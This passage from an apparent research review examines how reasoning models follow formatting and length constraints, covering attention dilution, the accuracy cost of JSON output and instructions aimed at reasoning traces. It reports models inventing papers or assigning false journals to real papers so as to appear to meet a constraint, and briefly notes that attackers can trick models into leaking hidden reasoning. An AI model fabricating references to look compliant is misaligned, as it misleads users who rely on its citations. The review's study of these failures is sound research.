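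A better test changes the length of the trace while keeping the problem the same. Fu and colleagues did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MathIF's 90 primary-school problems. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight.

This is the best evidence that extra reasoning can itself lower compliance, since difficulty can't explain the fall. But it comes from one small model and one set of easy problems. Besides lengthening its trace, forcing a model to continue after it has finished reasoning may make it reconsider a good answer, repeat itself or run out of tokens. A useful control would add the same number of tokens of neutral text, which would dilute attention without prompting the model to reconsider.

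### Why IFEval shows little effect of length

Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance on IFEval and ComplexBench. For each of 13 models, they correlated the number of reasoning tokens with how much the reasoning changed compliance.

| Benchmark | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest | Models with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −0.02 | −0.18 | +0.15 | 8 of 13 |
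| ComplexBench | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.14 | 4 of 13 |

The averages are close to zero, but the two lowest correlations on IFEval belong to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (−0.18) and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (−0.16), the two models that DeepSeek trained on long reasoning traces. With 541 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond about ±0.09. Most of the other models reasoned only because they were prompted to. The passages that Li and colleagues print run from a few sentences to a few paragraphs, while a MathIF trace can run to thousands of tokens. Dilution might therefore matter for long traces and be undetectable in short ones.

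Even for the two distilled models, length accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect of reasoning. On ComplexBench, their correlations were +0.03 and −0.05.

Senthil Kumar's results for Qwen3 don't fit the dilution explanation any better. Thinking lowers compliance with Precision constraints, so dilution should appear with those constraints if it appears anywhere, yet longer traces went with higher compliance (the correlation of +0.18 mentioned earlier). However, that correlation pools five models of different sizes, and it could be positive only because the models that comply more also write longer traces.

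Researchers could avoid most of these confounds by sampling many traces for the same prompt and comparing the longer ones with the shorter ones. This would keep the model, problem and constraint the same, although a trace might still be long because the attempt went wrong.

### Repeating the constraint after the trace

If the distance between the constraint and the answer is the problem, repeating the constraint just before the answer should help. Fu and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait" and then the original constraint to the end of the trace. The table shows compliance and the share of problems solved correctly, as percentages.

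| Model | Measure of compliance | Compliance, original | Compliance, repeated | Correct, original | Correct, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Hard accuracy | 17.14 | 21.66 | 31.67 | 22.38 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Soft accuracy | 32.26 | 33.14 | 51.90 | 30.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Hard accuracy | 43.81 | 59.29 | 70.00 | 63.81 |

Qwen3-32B satisfied every constraint on 65 more of the 420 prompts, a gain far too large to be due to chance. The smallest model did so on 19 more, a gain that would happen by chance about 10% of the time, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B hardly improved.

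All three models solved fewer problems. Qwen3-32B's score fell 6 points and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's fell 22, so the repetition hurt the latter far more than it helped.

Qwen3-32B's gain shows that many of its failures were avoidable, since it could satisfy the constraints when reminded, but the gain is weaker evidence for dilution. Under uniform attention, position makes no difference, and a second copy of the constraint only doubles the number of constraint tokens. In the example with an 8,000-token trace, the constraint's share would rise from 0.25% to 0.49%, still far below the 4% it would hold after 400 tokens. If attention explains the gain, the model must give extra weight to recent text, which would be an effect of distance rather than dilution.

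Repeating the constraint after "Wait" may also emphasize it, leading the model to treat it as more important than the problem, which would also explain why correctness fell. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* found that a reminder at the start of the trace also raises compliance on IFEval. A reminder there is almost as far from the answer as the prompt is, so closeness to the answer can't be the only reason reminders work. Inserting the same reminder at the start, middle and end of MathIF traces would show how much its position matters.

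### How a prompt's imprint fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how long prompts keep affecting a model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that the model has at every token and that each layer updates. Xiang gave a model two different prompts and followed each with the same human-written text. Because the later text is identical, any remaining difference between the two hidden states must come from the prompts.

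This difference, which Xiang calls the prompt offset, shrinks roughly as a power of the number of tokens since the prompt:

offset after t tokens ≈ constant × t^(−α)

Here α is a decay exponent, unrelated to the α in constraint attention. An exponent of 1 would match the rate at which a prompt's share shrinks under uniform attention. In trained models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, the exponent was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers. With an exponent of 0.6, making a text ten times as long leaves a quarter of the offset. If the same law held for long traces, going from 400 to 8,000 tokens would leave 17% of the offset, while the constraint's share under uniform attention would fall to 6% of its earlier value.

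The offset fades more slowly than it would from dilution alone because tokens that attend to the prompt carry some information about it, which tokens further along can read. Xiang calls this relay. Untrained models relay more and had exponents of only 0.2 to 0.5, so training makes the prompt's influence fade faster. This plausibly helps a trained model concentrate on recent and relevant text.

The rate depended little on how much the prompts differed. In the last measured layer of a trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the exponent was 0.69 for prompts that differed by one word and 0.70 for unrelated sentences.

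Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the offset must eventually disappear. For a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers, it is at most

constant × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t.

The theorem assumes a limit on how large attention scores can get. Its bound becomes useful only when the text length t is far larger than P × exp(Δ), where P is the prompt length and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores at a given position. In the early layers of the trained 160-million-parameter model, Δ was typically about 17, so with a 100-token prompt, the text would have to be far longer than two billion tokens. The theorem therefore places no practical limit on how well a model can retain its instructions through a reasoning trace.

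The experiments also cast doubt on attention weights as a measure of a prompt's influence. Attention to the prompt predicted how fast the offset shrank only during a short period early in training. Later, much of the weight went to attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one in the prompt, that receive a lot of attention but carry little information about the prompt. Li and colleagues' measure of constraint attention averages over all heads and could be misleading for the same reason. The average might barely change when the few heads that carry the rule do, and it might also change a lot without affecting how well the model follows the rule.

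It is uncertain how far these results apply to reasoning models. The offset experiments used models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, texts of up to about 2,000 tokens and no reasoning traces. The later text was also unrelated to the prompt, whereas a model's own text usually contains signs of the instruction that produced it.

In a small test with freely generated text, Xiang trained a classifier to tell which of two prompts had produced a passage. After 512 tokens, it could identify the prompt's language 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could not detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or the prompt's genre. The language remained detectable because each new word continues a text already in that language.

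Formatting rules for a final answer lack this advantage. A reasoning trace full of commas and capitals does not reinforce a rule against them unless the model writes the rule down. Even a written reminder may be far from the start of the answer. Senthil Kumar found that the passage most relevant to the constraint came in the first third of the trace about half the time, although a second measure of relevance placed it later.

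### Boosting attention to the instruction

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens as the text grew. With n tokens in the context and a prompt of P tokens, the increase was

s × ln(n / P),

where s sets the strength. This multiplies each prompt token's weight by (n/P)^s before the model rescales the weights to sum to one. At s = 1, it cancels dilution under uniform attention. In the 8,000-token example, s = 0.5 would multiply the weights by 9 and raise the constraint's share from 0.25% to about 2%.

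The table shows the result for the trained 160-million-parameter model. As a placebo, Xiang boosted a stretch of text just after the prompt equally strongly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase means worse predictions.

| Strength (s) | Decay exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity, prompt boosted | Decay exponent, placebo | Perplexity, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
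| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting attention to the prompt slowed the fading much more than the placebo did. This is good evidence that lost attention causes much of the fading in this model, because the experiment changed attention directly.

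The boost also made models follow an instruction more reliably. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Without a boost, 31% of the outputs were entirely in French, and with s = 0.5, 94% were. For the 1.5B model, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. A constant boost of the same average strength worked just as well for the larger model. Extra attention helped, but there was no sign that it had to grow with the length of the text, as it would to cancel dilution.

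The gains were smaller in conversations of eight turns. The 1.5B model stayed in French throughout 78% of conversations without a boost and 91% with the stronger of two growing boosts. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the difference is about four conversations and could easily be chance.

Other methods of steering attention also improve compliance. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) raises the instruction's share of attention only when it falls below a target, and reports consistent gains across four tasks and seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a fixed amount to the instruction's attention scores in every head.

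These gains do not show that reasoning had reduced attention to the constraint, since boosting attention might help just as much when a model answers without reasoning. Researchers could test this directly by boosting attention to the constraint only while the model writes its final answer, once with thinking on and once with it off. If lost attention explains why thinking lowers compliance with Precision constraints, the boost should help more with thinking on and narrow the gap between the modes.

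Too much attention to the instruction also causes problems. When Xiang made the 1.5B model write to a fixed length, the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended, and the effect was much weaker in conversations, where replies could end naturally. *Spotlight Your Instructions* also warns that boosting attention that is already adequate can break a model's output, so its method boosts attention only when the instruction's share is too low.

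## The trade-off between obeying constraints and solving the task

Adding constraints to maths problems usually lowers a model's accuracy, but models that reason better don't necessarily follow constraints less. On MathIF, 21 of 23 reasoning models solved fewer problems when Fu and colleagues added constraints, yet the models that solved the most problems also tended to comply the most. Asking for an answer in JSON, a text format that software can read, can also lower accuracy, although three recent closed models lost little or none. If the task has a short answer, a model can usually avoid most of the loss by reasoning first and formatting afterwards.

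### Solving problems with and without constraints

The table shows the percentage of MathIF's 420 problems that nine of the models solved.

| Model | Correct, no constraints | Correct, with constraints | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 65.48 | 67.62 | +3.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 70.95 | 68.81 | −3.0% |
| s1-32B | 62.86 | 60.95 | −3.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.62 | 70.00 | −3.6% |
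| Qwen3-14B | 71.43 | 64.29 | −10.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.43 | 57.62 | −19.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.19 | 54.05 | −24.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.76 | 36.43 | −39.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.86 | 31.67 | −40.1% |

Qwen3-14B, the most compliant model, solved 300 problems without constraints and 270 with them, a 10% drop. The scores of the six R1-distilled models fell by between 19% and 40%.

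Fu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes models more vulnerable than reinforcement learning does, but two other models on their list don't fit this pattern. s1-32B was also trained only by fine-tuning on long traces, and it lost 3%. DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview was made by further training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning, and it still lost 38%. The large losses may have more to do with DeepSeek's particular recipe than with fine-tuning in general.

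Some of the lost accuracy may also be correct answers that the scoring program failed to read. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found this when they compared maths answers in free text with answers in formats such as JSON. Their program marked "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" as wrong because the reference answer was "3,5,7", and it made such mistakes more often when the model had to use a format. When they used a language model to judge the answers instead, the average loss from formatting fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

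MathIF also compares each result with a reference answer, so constraints such as putting quotation marks around the answer could cause the same problem. One of its results suggests this. In the four models for which Fu and colleagues separated results by problem source, constraints reduced accuracy by a larger fraction on primary-school problems than on AIME problems. We would expect the opposite if constraints mainly disrupted difficult reasoning.

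### Are correct answers less likely to comply?

Fu and colleagues also sorted four models' answers by whether they were correct and whether they met every constraint. They report that fewer answers met both criteria than met only one, and conclude that models often sacrifice one goal for the other.

A small overlap doesn't show this, because it would occur even if correctness and compliance were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B complied on 27.86% of prompts and was correct on 32.14%. If the two were independent, the expected shares would be

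both: 0.2786 × 0.3214 = 9.0%

only correct: 0.3214 × (1 − 0.2786) = 23.2%

only compliant: 0.2786 × (1 − 0.3214) = 18.9%

Under independence, "both" is smaller than "only correct" whenever compliance is below 50%, and smaller than "only compliant" whenever accuracy is below 50%. The same calculation for all four models gives these percentages:

| Model | Compliant | Correct | Both (expected) | Only correct (expected) | Only compliant (expected) |
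|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9 | 32.1 | 9.0 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 31.7 | 5.4 | 26.2 | 11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 14.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 13.6 | 51.9 | 7.0 | 44.9 | 6.5 |

Only Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B should have slightly more answers in the "both" group than in the "only compliant" group, and the difference is about two prompts.

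If there were a trade-off, clearly fewer responses would both solve the task and obey the constraints than if the two were independent. The comparison should also use problems of similar difficulty, since hard problems lower both accuracy and compliance, which could hide a trade-off.

### Do better reasoners obey less?

On MathIF, models that solve more problems also tend to comply more often. Across the 23 models, the correlation between accuracy without constraints and hard accuracy is about +0.77. One exception is Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which solves 65% of the problems but fully complies on only 15%. The models also differ in size, developer and training, so the correlation doesn't show that training for reasoning improves compliance. But it is hard to reconcile with the "inherent trade-off" that Fu and colleagues describe, because if better reasoning necessarily reduced obedience, the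 best problem-solvers should comply least.

Results on other tasks are similar. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave models questions they could answer correctly, then reversed the instruction. The smallest models almost always still gave the usual answer, and larger models followed the reversed instruction more often as size increased. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on business questions with supporting documents and counted 1,202 broken instructions with thinking off and 1,094 with it on.

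Some training improves maths but reduces compliance with instructions, as with Qwen2.5-7B. This trade-off is not inevitable, since the training runs by Yamashita and colleagues improved both. Whether a constraint makes the task itself harder is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from experiments with output formats.

### What a request for JSON costs

Lee and colleagues gave ten models 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The models answered in free text and in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each format had a reasoning field before the answer field, so a model could still show its working. A correct answer counted even if the model broke the format.

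All runs specified the format in the prompt, and some also enforced it through constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The table shows average accuracy on the three tasks with thinking off.

| Model | Free text | Change, format requested | Change, format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
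| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open, and all of them lost accuracy. Their average accuracy fell from 61.5% in free text to 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when the software enforced it. The request accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt requested a format.

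One likely reason is that the formats led models to reason less. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-text versions. Answers were most likely to go from right to wrong when the output's length changed most, in either direction.

Enforcement had a larger effect in some cases than the average suggests. On the maths problems alone, asking for JSON lowered the open models' scores by 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. GPT-5.4-nano did well with enforced JSON but lost 59 points on maths when the software enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think OpenAI's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

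*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite pattern. On 200 primary-school maths problems, three models lost little or nothing when the prompt requested JSON. Enforcing JSON lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and on the other study's harder maths problems it lost 9.1 points from the JSON request alone. The results may therefore differ partly because the problems differed in difficulty, since a model can shorten its reasoning on an easy problem and still solve it.

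Enforcement can also make a very small model much less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into JSON for a calendar program. When only the prompt requested JSON, every output was valid and 91.5% had the right details. With enforcement, every output was still valid, but only 48.0% had the right details. Of the 104 failures, 102 had the wrong duration and no other error. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one. This pattern looks more like a problem with how this set-up generated numbers than a general loss of reasoning, but a check for valid JSON would have missed it.

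### Token limits and elaborate schemas

Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that Lee and colleagues found unharmed, but Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports that its accuracy on 100 hard competition problems fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON.

The two studies used very different schemas (a schema is the list of fields that the JSON must contain). Lee and colleagues required only the reasoning and the answer, and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan's main schema also required, among other things, a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, likely pitfalls, a check on every step and an alternative method of verification. The limit was 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached it on 49% of the problems. Fan then raised the limit:

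| Output | Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7 |
| Long JSON schema | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5 |
| Long JSON schema | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7 |
| Long JSON schema | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0 |

Most of the loss disappeared. In a separate batch, Haiku scored 90.3% with a two-field schema and 86.0% in free text. The two papers therefore agree that JSON doesn't hurt Haiku on these problems when the schema is short and the model has enough tokens.

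The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the long schema, even though none of its responses reached the limit. When Fan asked for the same analysis in prose instead of JSON, the model scored 53.7%. So about 9 of the 28 points lost came from the extra analysis and 19 from having to put it in JSON. The loss was smaller with simpler schemas and nearly vanished with two fields.

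Fan explains these results by "spare capacity", meaning that formatting competes with reasoning for limited resources and so hurts a model only when the task is already close to the model's limit. This fits GPT-4o-mini, which lost little on primary-school problems. It fits the comparison between Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less well. The two had almost the same accuracy in free text, but requiring JSON lowered Sonnet's score only from 89.3% to 88.7%. On problems both models solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665, so Sonnet had more room for the extra fields.

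Sonnet's immunity is also less certain than the original results suggest. When Fan later reran the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and leaves the reruns out of the main results. But a change that affected only the long schema would suggest that Sonnet's performance with it is fragile.

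Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems. Accuracy fell 5.3 points, from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. Opus solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a gap at least this large that chance would produce about 9% of the time. Opus also lost 4.0 points on graduate-level science questions. Chance would produce the combined gap from both tests 2.4% of the time, but Fan chose to combine them after seeing the results. On a set of much harder maths problems, 41 were solved only in free text and 40 only in JSON. JSON may slightly reduce frontier models' accuracy, but this evidence doesn't establish that it does.

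### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If formatting interferes with reasoning, a model should do better when it finishes the reasoning first. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, they switched thinking on, so that the model reasoned freely in its trace before writing the formatted answer. In the other, they had the model answer in free text without mentioning the format, then asked it in a second request to convert the answer.

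The table shows accuracy for two of the models. The formatted results are averages over the four formats and several versions of the prompt.

| Model and task | Free text | Formatted | Formatted in a second pass | Free text, thinking on | Formatted, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, maths | 84 | 77 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B, logic puzzles | 65 | 58 | 66 | 77 | 78 |
| OLMo-3-7B, maths | 91 | 84 | 91 | 90 | 90 |
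| OLMo-3-7B, logic puzzles | 69 | 66 | 71 | 52 | 51 |

For Qwen3-32B, both methods removed the loss. Thinking also made the model better at the problems themselves.

The last row shows that thinking can reduce accuracy. OLMo-3-7B was far less accurate on the logic puzzles with thinking on than with thinking off in either style, even though formatting lowered its accuracy by less than a point when thinking was on. Long traces probably used up the 8,192 tokens before the model reached an answer. Across all six open models, thinking significantly improved formatted accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons and significantly reduced it in 11. A second pass improved it in 42 and reduced it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens.

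Fan tested a version that needs only one request, in which the prompt told the model to solve the problem in free text and then rewrite the solution as JSON. Haiku scored 82.0% this way and 54.3% with the long schema, and GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7% and 37.4%. But the final JSON had just three top-level fields, so the models also had much less to fill in. Both models did at least as well with a two-field schema and no separate reasoning stage, so the shorter schema may have contributed as much to the improvement as delaying the JSON did.

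Putting a reasoning field before the answer may often be enough to preserve accuracy in a structured format. GPT-4o solved 56.3% of Fan's problems in free text, 17.0% in JSON with only an answer field, and 58.7% in JSON that also had a reasoning field. *Prove What You Can* (2026) put such fields at the start of each part of its schema for logic problems. Accuracy with this schema, averaged over recent models, was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step answers on one dataset and slightly higher on the others.

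Enforcing the format after the reasoning is finished does not seem to reduce accuracy. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models joined the last letters of several words, first reasoning freely and then giving the result in JSON. Enforcing the format raised average accuracy by 1 to 3 points in every model, although the margins of error are large. Ray also found, in a small test of four models, that 40.7% of answers were correct when the models reasoned before formatting, compared with 26.8% when the software enforced an answer-only schema from the start.

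### Writing inside a format

Thinking did not help with writing in the same way. Lee and colleagues had models complete writing tasks in LaTeX, a document markup language, and a language model scored the results out of 100. The table shows how far each score fell below the score for free text in the same thinking mode.

| Model | One pass, thinking off | One pass, thinking on | Two passes, thinking off | Two passes, thinking on |
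|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −8.4 | −0.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −13.7 | −11.9 | −6.1 | −4.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −6.8 | −6.5 | −4.2 | −12.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −4.8 | −7.9 | −1.5 | −1.1 |

With one pass, thinking widened the gap for two models and narrowed it slightly for the other two. A second pass helped more, except for SmolLM3-3B with thinking on. The judge gave similar scores after Lee and colleagues removed the LaTeX commands, so the text itself had become worse.

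A plausible reason is that the model can solve a maths problem in its reasoning trace before formatting the answer, but it still has to compose an essay's sentences while producing the markup. With two passes, it writes the essay first and then adds the markup.

Formats may also make answers less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models open questions such as "Pick a word" and measured how unusual their choices were. The average fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 in JSON, meaning the choices became more predictable. On the word question, "serendipity" rose from 41% of the answers to 64%.

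### Constraints that a correct solution already meets

A constraint can itself make a problem harder. Explaining a proof in 20 words, for example, is difficult even for someone who understands it. The constraints that Qi and colleagues used should not add this kind of difficulty, because each model's own correct solutions already met them. If a solution had 20 sentences, the new prompt might ask for at least 18. They added five constraints at once, on length, keywords, style, method and structure, and measured how many of its previously solved tasks each model still solved.

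| Model | Maths | Questions that combine several facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.3% | 73.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs that three people owned. It correctly worked out 40, 36 and 46, checked each number, and then gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

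These scores exaggerate the harm, because the test includes only tasks that the model had already solved. Any change to the prompt can turn some right answers into wrong ones, but the test leaves out the wrong answers that the same change would correct. As a check, Qi and colleagues reworded the maths problems to be as long as the constrained prompts without adding any constraints. Six models then solved 94.6% of the problems on average, compared with 89.4% when the prompts had constraints. The loss from rewording alone is about half of the total loss, although they call it negligible.

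Many of the code failures also came from the form of the output rather than the reasoning. One prompt specified a function's name and asked for the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash added "close" to the specified name, so the tests could not find the function, although its logic was correct. On maths problems, models that answered directly made more reasoning errors, while models that reasoned first often reached the right solution but presented it in the wrong form.

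A model can also do well on this test by ignoring the constraints. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B kept 95.8% of its correct maths answers, compared with 92.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but it met only 52.8% of the constraints on IFEval, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct met 87.4%. It was also one of the two models that lost no accuracy under constraints on MathIF. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B lost little accuracy on MathIF too, but they followed the constraints about as well as any model of their size. A fair comparison would report how often each model both solves the task and meets the constraints.

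### Facts that change to fit a constraint

Obeying a constraint can also reduce accuracy when the model knows few true answers that satisfy it. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so many of the papers a model knows best would violate the journal requirement. The models had no search tools, and the prompt required them to fill in every field of each reference.

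Twenty students looked up the references, and Niimi checked their work. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the three kinds of error. It may include real journal articles with small mistakes, such as a wrong page number.

| Reference | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
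| Real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper with a false journal | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real journal article | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

With reasoning, both models broke the rule much less often but gave more false references. For example, one model attributed a well-known NeurIPS paper on forecasting to an IEEE journal and made up the volume and page numbers. Such errors are hard to spot because the title and authors are real.

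Real journal articles replaced most of the violations, although Niimi describes the change as a trade of honest violations for distortions. For GPT-5.2, the share of real journal articles rose by 53 percentage points, while the combined share of false journals and invented papers rose by 9. References that appeared to obey the rule were also more reliable with reasoning on. About 25% of GPT-5.2's were false, compared with 51% with reasoning off. For Gemini, the figures were 34% and 38%. GPT-5.2 also gave more fully accurate references, from journals or elsewhere (166 of 250, up from 140), while Gemini gave fewer (123, down from 158).

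The prompt also demanded ten journal articles for every topic, so a model that ran short could not comply without giving false references. Niimi recommends letting a model say that it can't meet a constraint. Repeating the experiment with permission to list fewer than ten articles would show how many false references come from reasoning itself and how many from the demand for ten.

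## Instructions about the reasoning itself

Reasoning models mostly ignore instructions about how to reason. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models instructions such as "use no commas" for either the reasoning trace or the final answer. Average compliance was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the answer. The most likely cause is a lack of training, since later work raised one model's compliance in the trace from 13% to 97% with little loss of mathematical ability.

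### Why a user might instruct the trace

The benchmarks in earlier sections delete the reasoning trace and score only the final answer. An instruction such as "reason only in French" applies to the trace, not the answer. A model can follow instructions about its answer but not those about its trace, or the reverse.

A user who reads only French may want a model to reason in French so that they can check its reasoning. A customer who pays by the token may want the reasoning kept under 80 words, and a developer may want it in JSON so that a program can process each step. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives privacy as another reason to control the reasoning. Reasoning traces often repeat names or passwords from the prompt, and an attacker can sometimes trick a model into copying a hidden trace into its answer.

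Instructions about the reasoning trace are probably harder to follow than instructions about the answer. A model can use its trace to plan an answer that satisfies a constraint, but it has nowhere to plan the trace itself. In one of Kwon and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to add 10 and 5 using fewer than five words of reasoning. It began by remarking that the user wanted fewer than five words, which already broke the limit.

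### The same instruction in two places

ReasonIF has 300 questions from five sources: GSM8K and AIME, which MathIF also uses, AMC (another American school mathematics competition), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Each question comes with one of six types of instruction:

| Type | What the reasoning must do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Use only a given language, such as Chinese | 52 |
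| Word limit | Stay under a given number of words | 53 |
| Disclaimer | End with an exact phrase | 49 |
| JSON | Be in JSON format | 47 |
| Capitals | Be in English and all capitals | 43 |
| Commas | Contain no commas | 56 |

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GLM-4.5-Air and the 235B Qwen3 Thinking model. In one run, the instruction applied to the reasoning trace. In the other, the model also had to write out its reasoning in the final answer, and the instruction applied to that text. Both scores concern reasoning, but the model writes the second version after it has already worked on the problem. That version can be shorter and better planned, which makes most of these instructions easier to follow.

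Every model followed instructions less often in its reasoning trace than in its answer. Qwen3 scored highest on both, with 25.0% in the trace and 78.7% in the answer. All six models scored zero in the trace on the JSON and capitals instructions, although GPT-OSS-120B followed 75% of the JSON instructions in its answers.

The models did much better on language instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 followed all 52 of them. Those successes account for 17 percentage points of its overall compliance rate, which was at most 25%, so it complied at most 9% of the time on the other five types.

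The models might have misunderstood which text the instruction applied to, since the prompt mentioned only "your reasoning". Kwon and colleagues tried a prompt that named the trace's markers on three models, and it made no significant difference. But some models seem to follow instructions for the trace in the wrong place. In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), models were told to open their reasoning on 198 GPQA questions with the sentence "I am a large language model." Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so more than half the time, and both only slightly more. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B put the sentence at the start of the final answer instead.

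A long trace can't have drawn these models' attention away from the instruction, because the sentence was due before the trace had any length.

### What a model scores by ignoring the instruction

A single word limit would be nearly impossible for some models to meet and easy for those that reason briefly. Kwon and colleagues therefore set each model's limit at the 20th percentile of the lengths of its reasoning traces without any instruction. About 20% of its ordinary traces already fall below that limit, so 20% compliance means the instruction had no effect.

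However, the limits in the actual benchmark all come from GPT-OSS-120B, which usually writes the shortest traces of the six models. A wordier model that ignored these limits would score well below 20%, and it would have to cut its reasoning much more to comply. The 20% rule therefore holds only for GPT-OSS-120B.

The language instructions have a similar baseline. Fourteen of the 52 specify English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27%. Kwon and colleagues report that every model scored above 27%, but the lowest scores may not reflect any instruction following.

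If GPT-OSS-120B ignored every instruction and always reasoned in English, it would pass those 14 prompts and about 11 of the 53 word limits. That is 8% of the benchmark, not counting any traces that happen to contain no commas. The average of 15.6% therefore probably includes a good deal of accidental compliance.

### Compliance on harder questions

Compliance in the trace was lower on sources where the models got fewer questions right. Kwon and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy and compliance across the five sources, first directly and then with an adjustment for the length of the reasoning:

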